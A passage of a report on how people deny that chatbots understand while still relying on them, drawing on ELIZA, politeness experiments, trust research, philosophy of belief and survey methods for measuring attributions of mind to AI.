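# Measuring the gap between what people say about AI's understanding and how much they rely on it

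## How people came to deny that machines understand while treating them as if they did

A hypothetical bookkeeper might tell a colleague that the chatbot she uses at work understands nothing about tax and only predicts which words tend to follow others. That afternoon, she copies its answer about a client's travel expenses into a tax return without looking up the rule. Many readers will know someone like her. Her stated belief, meaning what she says about the system when asked, seems to conflict with her behaviour. In this report, "the gap" means a measured difference between the two, whatever its cause.

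Psychologists, computer scientists and engineers have each studied part of this mismatch. Their studies are about people, and the mismatch would be worth measuring whether or not chatbots really understand. The puzzle is how what the bookkeeper says fits with what she does. Her copying is not necessarily a mistake, since the chatbot may be right and she may have good reason to expect that.

### ELIZA and its users

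The observation that people deny machines understand while treating them as if they did is about sixty years old. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that gave typed replies to typed sentences. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained in detail how the program worked, partly because he thought it would stop seeming magical once people saw how it produced its replies.

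ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and worked from the highest-ranked one it found. Each keyword came with patterns for splitting a sentence into pieces and rules for building a reply from them. For example, the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then put the third piece into a stock phrase, without using its meaning, to produce "What makes you think I hate you". When a sentence held no keyword, the program typed a remark that would fit almost anywhere or went back to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

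Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Users made the same allowance for ELIZA, crediting it with background knowledge and insight that, as he pointed out, they had supplied themselves.

Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to persuade that ELIZA was not human. He saw a danger in "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", because people were already basing important decisions on computer output. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* takes its title from other users' wish to be alone with the program. In a much-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of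 all conversations.

These stories don't quite show the gap, though they are often told as its first examples. The subjects who took ELIZA for a person held a false belief, and their behavior matched it. The secretary's anger can be explained without any belief about the program, since people get furious with someone who reads their diary even though they don't think the diary understands them. ELIZA's users did show that a very simple program can get people to confide in it.

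### Polite to a computer, and denying it

The first record of this denial comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and his colleagues began in the early 1990s. They tested whether people show computers a courtesy they show each other. If a teacher asks you how the lesson went, you answer more kindly than you would if a stranger asked about the same teacher.

In the best-known version, 30 Stanford undergraduates, all used to working with computers, took a lesson on a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. It told every student that they had got the same eight questions right, and praised its own teaching. The on-screen text used "this computer" and never "I", and there was no voice or face. The students then rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "warm". Ten gave their ratings on the computer that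 had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) found that the students who used the teaching computer gave more positive and more uniform ratings than either of the other groups. A second study, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

According to Nass, participants in such experiments firmly denied having been polite to a machine, even though they had behaved politely toward it. The evidence for their politeness is stronger than the evidence for their denial, because the experiments measured politeness with a rating scale and comparison groups, while Nass describes the denial only in general terms, without saying how many people denied it.

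*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed this series of experiments, in which people had applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned favours to them and responded to their "personalities". Nass and Moon explained this behaviour with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness, in which a cue such as language or turn-taking sets off a well-practised social script and the person does not stop to ask whether it fits. They rejected two other explanations, that people really think of computers as human-like and that they are social towards them on purpose. On this account, the participants' only belief about computers was the one they stated, and they acted against it out of habit.

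In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) made the boldest version of the claim, that everyone often responds to media as if it were real life. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and that a few decades of computers could not have changed that. If they were right, neither experience nor the passage of time should weaken the effect.

### What happened when others tried it

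For almost thirty years nobody repeated the politeness experiment step by step. Heyselaar (2023) did so in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, using the original scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that grew out of Nass's work. In the original, students who answered on the teaching computer gave it an average of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered next door. In the replication, both groups gave it an average of 5.7.

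The original difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a study of manners, and it came from ten people per group. Heyselaar's sample was big enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect a third of that size. An effect as large as the original almost certainly did not exist in 2022, when the new participants took part.

The reason the effect was absent is harder to settle. Heyselaar's explanation is that students in the early 1990s had hardly ever met a computer that did anything social, and that the effect fades as a technology becomes ordinary. Looser replications with other machines have had mixed results, which Heyselaar sorts by how new the machine was to the participants. The effect appeared with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. That sorting looks generous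 to the explanation, since it is not obvious that a chatbot was already familiar in 2003 while a robot was still new in 2016.

Heyselaar also suggests that the participants next door may have been polite too. People now assume that computers share data, so they may have thought the first machine would see their answers. This fits the results, since both new groups scored close to the original polite group. But these were different students in a different country, and a score of 5.7 in 2022 may simply mean that they liked the lesson.

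Other work had already cast doubt on the idea that people respond to computers socially just as they do to humans. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred to an interviewer, or tried to engage and appease it, more when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer.

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, are far more sociable than a 1990s desktop computer. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result but predicts that the social effect will still hold for chatbots, because they are new and give off stronger social cues. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of Princeton research slides, provides a small piece of evidence. Each of 23 people held spoken conversations in a brain scanner with partners labelled either human or AI, though every partner was the same AI system.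 Participants rated the conversations with "humans" as better and felt more connected in them, but Metzgar detected no drop in the politeness of their own speech when the label was "AI". With 23 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and politeness may be a habit of speech more than a response to a particular partner.

### Trust and reliance

Politeness to a machine does little harm, but the bookkeeper's conduct could cost her client money. The vocabulary for such conduct comes from engineers who study automated systems such as autopilots. In one of their cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People can also rely on automation too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

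In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether person or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot, accepting the answer or handing over the task. Earlier writers had used "trust" for both and got confusing results.

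People can deny that a machine understands and still rely on it because several steps lie between belief and behaviour. In a sequence that Lee and See took from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload can change what people do without changing what they think, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on. The bookkeeper believes the chatbot understands nothing, but she might also think it usually gets expenses right, and she might have copied its answer mainly because she had a five o'clock deadline. Her copying the answer therefore doesn't show that she secretly thinks the chatbot understands.

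Trust also has to be inferred rather than observed, and it matters only where there is both uncertainty and risk, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available methods. Someone who takes a chatbot's suggestion for a birthday card shows very little trust, because a bad suggestion does no harm. Lee and See were less interested in how much people trust machines than in calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.

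### Two beliefs or one

Suppose the bookkeeper would copy the chatbot's answer even on a quiet day. The dual-beliefs hypothesis is that she holds two conflicting views of the chatbot, one that shows in what she says and another in what she does. *The Embodied Hijack* recently made a similar argument, tracing responses to AI back to minds that evolved long before it. It draws on a systematic review in which users regularly ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none, most of all when the systems produced language and responded to what the user had just said. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people over-detect minds because it was safer for early humans to mistake the wind for a lion than a lion for the wind, and that they may do this with chatbots without being aware of it.

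The fact that people ascribe goals to a chatbot is only weak evidence that they believe it understands. People who deny that thermostats think still say that one "thinks" it is cold, and few would call this a contradiction. Philosophers also disagree about whether an automatic response counts as a belief if the person would disown it.

The main rival to dual beliefs is the simpler explanation that people can rely on something without thinking it understands, as they do with thermometers and train timetables. If the bookkeeper thinks the chatbot understands nothing but is nearly always right about travel expenses, her words and conduct are consistent. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) give this view some support in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They found that people's trust in a language model's advice related differently to whether they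 thought it had experiences, such as emotions, and whether they thought it was intelligent. A person can therefore deny that a chatbot has experiences and still have a reason to trust its advice.

She may also be wrong about the error rate. Reinecke and colleagues note that students know chatbots sometimes make things up but mostly do not know how often. Someone in that position relies on chatbots too much because she underestimates their error rate, not because she holds a hidden second belief.

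The disagreement is about what makes people rely on a system. If they rely on it more when it is more accurate, and less when they learn that it has been failing, the rival explanation of sensible tool use is enough. If they rely on it more because its replies are warmer or more fluent, with accuracy unchanged, that supports the idea of a second, unspoken view, though a person may also take fluency as a sign of accuracy. The politeness experiments carried such weight because flattering a desktop computer was of no use to anybody, so sensible tool use could not explain it. Heyselaar's result therefore weakens the case for dual beliefs somewhat.

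### Why measure it now

More than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to Metzgar. Many people also let AI agents act for them, for example by sending messages or making purchases. People can check AI's advice before acting on it, but when they hand a task to an agent, they may rely on dozens of its decisions without seeing any of them.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the bookkeeper misjudges how often the chatbot is wrong, showing her its error rate on tax questions should help. If she instead acts on an unspoken view of the chatbot, a notice that it does not truly understand will do little, because she already says so.

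Researchers use three kinds of measures to tell such cases apart. Self-report measures, such as questionnaires and interviews, ask people to describe their own beliefs, feelings or habits. They are the easiest to use, but *Measurement of Trust in Automation* criticizes the field for relying too heavily on a few popular ones. Implicit measures infer an attitude from speed, errors or automatic responses without asking about it. Nass's politeness experiment was similar, because the researchers compared ratings from different rooms rather than asking students whether they were being polite. Behavioural measures record what people do with a system's output, such as whether they switch to its answer, check it or hand over the whole job. Finding a gap between what people say and what they do requires both self-report and behavioural measures, taken from the same people and about the same system.

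## Deciding what would count as a contradiction

When the bookkeeper says that the chatbot understands nothing and then copies its answer into a tax return, she has not strictly contradicted herself, because copying an answer is not a statement. To get a contradiction, an observer has to add the premise that copying the answer makes sense only if the chatbot understands. People who notice the mismatch usually leave that premise unspoken.

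The first step in measuring the gap is to write down the exact statement, the exact act and the premise that makes them conflict, since each is easy to leave vague. "AI understands nothing" could mean that AI has no experiences, that it does not grasp what words refer to, or that it cannot handle a question it has not seen before, and someone may believe one of these without the others. "She uses it for tax" could mean that she asks which form to fill in or that she files a return nobody has read. Whether an act makes sense depends on what the person believes and wants, not on whether the system really understands, so the premise would be that someone with her aims would do this only if she believed that the system understands.

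One way to test the premise is to look for a good reason a person could give for the act while believing that the system understands nothing. If such a reason is easy to find, the premise is false. If it is hard to find, the premise has some support, and the researcher can then ask whether the person had that reason.

### Four things she might do

Suppose the bookkeeper holds the strongest version of her view, that no AI system understands anything, including words, facts and people. In one week she does four things with the chatbot.

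On Monday she asks the chatbot for the population of Portugal. This doesn't conflict with what she has said about its understanding. To rely on the figure, she only has to think that the chatbot usually gets such figures right, and it could do that without understanding them, as a printed almanac does. If the figure is wrong, she has overestimated the chatbot's accuracy, but she hasn't contradicted herself unless she also said that chatbots usually get figures wrong.

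On Tuesday the bookkeeper sends a condolence letter that the chatbot wrote, without reading it. To count this as a contradiction, we would have to assume that only a writer who understands a loss can write a fitting letter about it. That is somewhat plausible, since a sentence about a long and happy life would be cruel after the death of a child. But people also send printed cards whose writers knew nothing about the family, though they do at least read the card before signing it. By not reading the letter, the bookkeeper may be showing that she expects the chatbot to have grasped what matters. Or it may have written her twenty such letters that were all fine, or she may not care much how this one turns out. Only the first explanation is hard to reconcile with her statement.

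Many people would also object to the letter because it presents words she has never seen as her own sympathy. Her conduct conflicts with what she thinks condolence letters are for, and it would do so even if chatbots understood everything.

On Wednesday she pastes in a month of messages from a friend, reads the chatbot's verdict that the friend is jealous of her, and stops returning the friend's calls. The premise is much harder to avoid here. Most people think working out someone's motives takes understanding, and she has probably never learned whether the chatbot's earlier readings of people were right, so she cannot point to a track record. She could still have a consistent reason. The chatbot may have pointed out a pattern that she recognised for herself, in which case she acted on her own judgment. Or she may think that statistics can predict motives without understanding them, much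 as insurers predict accidents without knowing the drivers, though she would need some evidence that this chatbot does it well.

A woman who says that a chatbot understands nothing may still tell it a secret she has told nobody else. This contradicts her statement only if she confided in order to be understood. She may have just wanted to put the secret into words, as she could have done in a diary, or she may have chosen the chatbot because she believes it understands nothing and so cannot judge her. Two people could type the same secret for different reasons, so a researcher who has only the chat logs cannot tell which of them, if either, acted against her own statement.

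### Trust or only reliance

Some philosophers would supply a broader premise, arguing that genuine trust is an attitude towards someone who has motives and can show good will or live up to a commitment. In their view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair, but they cannot trust it. One of these philosophers calls the idea of trusting AI "conceptual nonsense". If they are right, someone who says both that AI has no mind and that she trusts it is confused about trust, even if she never acts on its advice.

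Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that even if this is right, people may still treat AI as something they can trust, which is a separate question. They cite a preprint in which participants thought it made sense to talk about trusting an AI, but not about trusting the moon or a number. This is weak evidence that trust in AI is anything like trust between people, since people also say they trust a rope.

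The distinction between performance trust and moral trust is useful here. Performance trust is the expectation that a system will do its job well, while moral trust involves treating it as ethical and sincere. Asking a chatbot for a population figure needs only performance trust. Confiding in it because it "wants the best for me" needs moral trust, which conflicts with saying that it can't want anything. A researcher should therefore write down which kind of trust an act needs before counting it as a contradiction.

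Everett and colleagues also describe people who call AI untrustworthy yet change their moral judgments on its advice. In one cross-cultural preprint, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgments by similar amounts for both. Whether this counts as a contradiction depends on what the advice contained. If an adviser gives a reason, people can find it convincing without trusting the adviser.

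### What might explain a real mismatch

Suppose that, after this kind of scrutiny, we still believe the bookkeeper means what she says and dropped her friend because of the chatbot's verdict. Several explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

The most ordinary explanation is that she is using a tool sensibly. If so, her reliance should follow the chatbot's record, and she should hardly rely on it for matters where she has never seen it succeed. Another explanation is convenience, meaning that she relies on whatever takes the least effort. In that case she would ask another person if one were in the room, and on a bad evening she might have trusted a magazine's advice column just as readily. If either explanation is right, persuading her that chatbots understand should change her behavior very little.

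#### Beliefs that change with the situation

She may also believe different things at different times. In an interview with Tornikoski and Maalaoui (2019), in *Exploring the Theory of Planned Behavior*, the psychologist Icek Ajzen explains that the beliefs that come to mind while someone fills in a questionnaire can differ from those that come to mind when they act. When she fills in a questionnaire, the bookkeeper remembers that chatbots predict words, but she may not remember it at midnight, when she is upset and reading a fluent reply. We can easily test this by asking her at midnight. If she still says that the chatbot understands nothing while she takes its advice, her belief has not shifted.

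The philosopher Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, makes the more general objection that explanations of this kind leave open what a person believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. He also points out that someone can have two conflicting reactions at once, which a belief that switches back and forth cannot explain.

#### Acting as if

People can also act on something they do not believe, as when a mathematician assumes a premise to see what follows from it. Philosophers call this acceptance. In Robert Stalnaker's account, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true in some way and ignore, for the moment, the possibility that it is false. The bookkeeper might have decided to go along with the chatbot's readings of people until one of them turned out badly. Since acceptance is more or less deliberate, she should be able to say that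 she is doing this, and to stop when the stakes rise.

Pretence is looser. A reader who says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street means that he lives there in the stories, and a user may talk to a chatbot in the same spirit. If she is pretending, the pretence should not affect what she does outside it. She might wish the chatbot good night or confide in a character it is playing, but she would not drop a real friend because of something the character said.

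The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, as people do when they say that a robot lawnmower wants to avoid the trees. By his definition, the system need not really have these states, as long as ascribing them helps to explain and predict its behaviour. The stance accounts for a lot of everyday talk, such as "it thinks I mean the other client". It does not account for the dropped friend, because it is a way of predicting the chatbot. Someone might use it to foresee that the chatbot will call her friend jealous and still have no reason to think that the friend is jealous.

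#### What a denial can mean

Researchers who study how people deal with robots disagree about whether anyone can attribute a mental state to a machine without believing that the state is real. Some think people do this all the time, as they do with cartoon characters. Others argue that if attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it, nobody can do one without the other. People can say things non-literally, but it is hard to see what believing something non-literally would be. On this account, people who take the intentional stance accept that the robot has beliefs in order to predict its behavior, without attributing any beliefs to it.

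The names for the remaining views come from the philosophical debate about whether scientific theories describe real things. Someone holding any of the five could say "the robot believes this is an apple". A realist about robot minds means it literally. An eliminativist thinks the robot has no such belief and may say the sentence only to make a point to someone else. A reductionist also denies that the robot has beliefs but thinks some physical or computational state makes the sentence reasonable, for example that its object detector has returned "apple" and not "banana". A fictionalist means that the sentence is true within a story, and an agnostic takes no position on whether the robot has the belief.

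The classification is conceptual and not based on a survey, but it reveals a problem for anyone measuring the gap, because denials are just as ambiguous. When the bookkeeper says "it understands nothing", she may be an eliminativist, who thinks that nothing in the chatbot resembles understanding, or a reductionist, who thinks that something in it does the job that understanding does in people. The reductionist can take its advice on tax, and perhaps even on friends, without contradicting herself. A researcher who records only the denial will find a gap in both cases. Asking whether anything in the chatbot does the same job as understanding would separate them. People can also be realists about one mental state and not another, so a denial that AI has feelings does not settle what someone thinks about its grasp of tax law.

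#### Alief

None of these explanations fits someone who reacts before she has had time to think. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) starts with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Nobody would step onto it unless they were sure it would hold, yet one visitor clutched a guard's arm and did not dare move towards the middle. Gendler says such visitors believe the walkway is safe but "alieve" something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

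She defines an alief as a mental state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts triggers it by association. She draws many of her cases from the psychologist Paul Rozin. People in his studies hesitated to eat good fudge shaped like dog faeces. They were also reluctant to take sugar from a bottle labelled cyanide, even though they had watched the sugar go in and had stuck on the label themselves.

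Gendler rejects the ordinary explanations. The visitors and Rozin's subjects are not deceiving anyone, and they readily state their belief even though their behaviour does not fit it. They are not in doubt, since Rozin's subjects do not feel lucky afterwards to have escaped harm. Nor have they forgotten, because they can hesitate over the fudge while consciously thinking that it is fudge.

For chatbots, this predicts that people will respond quickly to surface cues such as a human voice or a warm phrase, even while thinking that the system understands nothing. That would fit someone who feels rude closing the window mid-conversation. It fits the case of the dropped friend less well, because ignoring calls for weeks takes a series of decisions. An alief might still have made the verdict feel more convincing when the user first read it.

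Other philosophers doubt that the new category is necessary. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The fudge may be one of them, since a person can know that it is harmless and simply not want it in her mouth. *Alief or belief?* argues that the right analysis varies with the case, so someone with a phobia of heights may need a different one from a visitor who merely hesitates. Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler draws too sharp a line between belief, which responds to evidence, and automatic reactions, which supposedly do not. When he starts parking in a new place, he soon turns the other way out of habit, and people often keep the opinions they profess despite evidence against them.

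#### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel's own example is Juliet, an imaginary white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white one does. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes this or that she doesn't. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except after it has run a print job. We can describe such a computer carefully by saying when it crashes, without having to decide whether it is "really" stable.

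For the bookkeeper, that would mean listing the situations in which she acts and feels as if the chatbot understands and those in which she does not. The dual-beliefs hypothesis is close to a view that Schwitzgebel rejects, that Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. He thinks that once someone has described Juliet's reactions in detail, saying she believes both adds only confusion.

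His criticism means that the hypothesis needs more evidence of a second belief than a single odd act. If the bookkeeper has a hidden belief that the chatbot understands people, it should affect her behavior in many situations. For example, she should be surprised when the chatbot misses an obvious joke and leave out background that a person would not need. Schwitzgebel's own view is harder to test, since almost any mixture of reactions would put her somewhere between believing and not believing. It is more useful as advice on what to record.

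Some of this disagreement is about the word "belief", which no experiment will settle. According to Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, belief has long seemed connected to both speech and action, but when the two conflict, only one connection can be part of what belief is. Intellectualists choose speech, so they hold that people whose words and actions conflict believe what they say. If they are right, the dual-beliefs hypothesis is false by definition. A researcher can avoid this dispute by reporting what people said and what they did separately, and by making no claim in the results about what they really believe.

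### Matching the statement to the act

A general opinion is a poor guide to a particular act, even when the two don't contradict each other. Ajzen recalls that in the 1960s social psychologists were surprised to find that attitudes hardly predicted behaviour. He and Martin Fishbein traced this to a mismatch in the measurements. Researchers had asked about broad attitudes, such as attitudes towards the church, then tried to predict specific acts, such as attending services.

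Their solution was the principle of compatibility, which holds that an attitude predicts behaviour well only when the researcher measures both at the same level of generality. They specified that level by the behaviour's target, action, context and time. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the existing studies in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* and found strong relations only where at least the target and the action corresponded closely. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* gives the example of organ donation, where "I intend to register as an organ donor this year" predicts registration much better than "I support organ donation". According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, the same problem affects measures that do not ask people anything, because these usually capture a global attitude while behaviour always happens in a particular setting.

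The statement "AI understands nothing" has a very broad target and doesn't specify an action, context or time. The bookkeeper's act was specific in all four respects. She copied this chatbot's answer into a return, for a client's travel expenses, on one particular afternoon. Comparing statements that general with acts that specific would show a weak relation even among perfectly consistent people.

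A researcher can fix the mismatch by comparing the general statement with a broad range of behaviour. An attitude towards religion, for example, does predict a combined measure of donating to the church, attending services and reading religious books. Alternatively, the researcher can narrow the statement to match the specific act.

Narrowing the statement can go too far. "I would copy this chatbot's answer about travel expenses without checking it" matches the act almost perfectly, but it is no longer about understanding. If the bookkeeper rejects that statement and then copies the answer, she has wrongly predicted her own behavior, which is a different finding. The statement has to be about understanding and also match the target and context of the act, for example "this chatbot does not understand the expenses rules well enough to apply them to my client". Even when the statement and the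 act are well matched, noisy measures can produce a gap that is not there.

The table pairs statements of this kind with acts from the week and lists what else would have to be true for the two to conflict.

| What she says | What she does | What would make them conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "AI understands nothing." | Looks up the population of Portugal | Nothing plausible: a source can give correct figures without understanding them |
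| "This chatbot often gets figures wrong." | Puts its population figure in a report without checking | She wants the figure to be right (the conflict is about accuracy) |
| "This chatbot cannot grasp what a death means to a family." | Sends its condolence letter unread | She cares whether the letter fits, and has no other reason to expect that it will |
| "This chatbot cannot understand why people act as they do." | Drops a friend because of its verdict on the friend's motives | She relied on its verdict, not her own reading of the messages, and has no other reason to think it accurate |
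| "This chatbot cannot understand what I tell it." | Confides a secret to it | She does it in order to be understood |

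## Asking people what they think AI understands

The bookkeeper in that table is invented, so her statements are tidy. Researchers have to ask real people what they think AI understands, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

Surveys have given different answers about how much inner life Americans see in ChatGPT. In mid-2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people to rate its capacity for consciousness from 1 to 100. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two-thirds of them saw some degree of consciousness in it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) is based on a survey from the same year that asked whether ChatGPT was sentient. People could answer yes, no or not sure, and 10% said yes. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues had 975 people rate 26 varied things,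 and ChatGPT and a rock were rated about equally capable of pleasure and pain.

All three results can be right. Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds included everyone who rated ChatGPT above the bottom of the scale, even at 2 out of 100. Someone who gives it a 2 would probably answer no if the only choices were yes, no and not sure. People who rate it alongside rocks, ants and humans can compare it with them. The questions also differed in wording, since one was about consciousness and another about sentience, so the answer format can't explain the whole spread.

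### Knowing and feeling

All three questions were about feeling and awareness, while the bookkeeper's claim is about understanding. Psychologists usually separate two kinds of belief about a mind. One is about agency, meaning whether it can make plans and carry them out, and the other is about experience, meaning whether it can have sensations and emotions. Ladak and colleagues trace this scheme to a survey in which people judged 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. People rated the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience about level with a dead person's.

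Researchers studying chatbots often call the agency side intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT on twenty mental states. The ten intelligence items, such as knowing, reasoning and planning, averaged 59 out of 100, and the ten experience items, such as fear, guilt and hope, averaged 12. The same split appeared in how the ratings correlated. People who rated ChatGPT high on happiness also tended to rate it high on hope and relief, but their happiness ratings did little to predict their memory ratings.

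"Understanding" is not one of the twenty items, and it is hard to say which list it belongs on. A questionnaire about robots in *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023) groups "understand" with deciding, learning and thinking. But *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues, uses the categories body, heart and mind, and counts "knowing things" as mind and "understanding how others are feeling" as heart. Participants gave language models an average of 4.7 out of 7 for the mind items and 2.6 for the heart items. Where "understanding" belongs depends on what is being understood, since understanding a tax rule is close to knowing it, while understanding grief seems to many people to require having felt something.

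One item in the 2023 survey fits this reading. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated language models 58 for thinking analytically, 42 for understanding human values and 32 for having feelings. A single item is weak evidence, and some respondents may have rated the models lower on understanding human values because they doubted that the models share those values, which is a separate concern.

If a survey asks only "Does AI understand?", each respondent has to decide what the AI is supposed to understand. Two people with the same views about AI can then give opposite answers because one was thinking of tax and the other of grief.

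### Whether, or how much

In January 2025, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American adults who used language models. It asked whether the model they used most "acts like it understands you". *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports that 13% said it did much of the time, 27% some of the time and 30% at least a small amount of the time, while 19% said not at all and 11% didn't know. The share who said their model acts like it understands them could therefore be reported as 13%, 40% or 70%, depending on which answers are counted. The centre's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* uses 40%.

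The words "acts like" are also a problem, because someone who is certain that a chatbot understands nothing can still agree that it acts as though it does. The item therefore measures how the chatbot's behavior seems to respondents, without showing whether they think it understands anything.

Sliding scales make the same cut-off problem worse, because researchers often set the cut-off at the very bottom. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, which used Colombatto and Fleming's scale, reports that 74% of 1,736 Polish respondents attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Colombatto and colleagues found that 57% did in the United States in 2024, but the median rating in that sample was 6 out of 100. It would be odd to say that someone who answers 6 believes ChatGPT is conscious. They may be leaving room for doubt, or they may not have thought the slider called for precision. Averages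 are no easier to interpret, since a mean of 32 for feelings does not mean that a third of people think chatbots feel.

Another objection to scales is that they treat having a mind as a matter of degree, which philosophers dispute. A yes/no question avoids this assumption, and a comparison partly avoids it. In the original survey with the baby and the robot, people compared two characters at a time. Later researchers wanted ratings of single machines, so *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), for example, replaced the comparison with a five-point scale from "not capable at all" to "extremely capable". This is more convenient, but it removes the second character as a fixed point of comparison.

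Forced choice makes the respondent pick one of several statements, which stops people from settling in the middle of a scale or agreeing with everything. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, describe it as a known way to reduce response bias in human personality tests. It can also change the result. In a study of taste, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that people preferred human art to AI art more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they gave numerical ratings. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Arndt and colleagues (2025), in *Within, Between, Forced Choice, or Likert Scale?*, examined how similar choices of method influence the recognition rates reported in studies of whether people read a robot's behaviour as its designer intended. For beliefs about minds, the best evidence that the format matters is still the contrast between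 two-thirds and 10% in 2023, but those figures came from different samples with different wording. A difference between a forced-choice figure from one year and a scale figure from another is therefore not good evidence of a trend.

### Room for people who have no view

Yes/no questions also have problems, which Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) tried to fix in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* A person without a settled view has to pick a side. It is often unclear whether the question is about today's robots or any robot that could ever exist. And a "yes" may express either belief or mere acceptance.

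The researchers kept three of the five views about robot minds described earlier. They took the classification from Datteri (2025), who noted that few studies of robots and their users are designed to find out whether people think robot minds exist. Sixty-six Swedish speakers read a statement for each view and chose the one that fitted best. For today's robots, the realist statement was that they "have thoughts and intentions", the anti-realist one that they "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", and the agnostic one "I don't know". Participants then answered the same question about robots in principle, including future ones. The researchers avoided the word "mind" because it can mean either feeling or thinking.

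Three people (5%) were realists about today's robots, 16 (24%) were agnostic and 47 (71%) were anti-realists. A yes/no question would have forced the 16 agnostics to choose, and the share of realists could have been anywhere from 5% to 29%. When asked about robots in principle, 12 people were realists and 34 were anti-realists. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between views of present and future AI. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, and both groups thought it unlikely that AI has subjective experience now but more likely than not that it will by the end of the century. If a question doesn't specify today's AI, some people may say yes because they are thinking of future machines.

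The remedy also needs work. Only the anti-realist statement contains the word "genuine", so a person who thinks robots have thoughts of some lesser kind could agree with both statements. "I don't know" covers both people who have thought about the matter and can't decide and people who have never thought about it. The sample was small, young and recruited for convenience, and the questions were about robots, which may bring to mind something quite unlike a chatbot.

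Thellman and colleagues also tested whether the answers were beliefs or acceptances. They had participants respond to 15 claims about the nature of thinking, such as "Insects can think", and then asked them again about robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. The researchers took this as a sign of belief because, in their view, people revise acceptances to keep them consistent but do not readily revise beliefs. The inference is shaky, as they partly acknowledge, because the exercise was short and generic. People who answer the same question twice within a few minutes may also want to be consistent.

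A simpler method would be to ask people separately what they believe about a chatbot and how they treat it while using it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* allows that some users who talk about an AI's thoughts and feelings are having harmless fun or playing a role, while a significant number may really mean it. Respondents can usually say which they are doing if the questionnaire asks both questions.

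### Which AI people have in mind

People answering survey questions about "AI" don't all have the same thing in mind. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer, but about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

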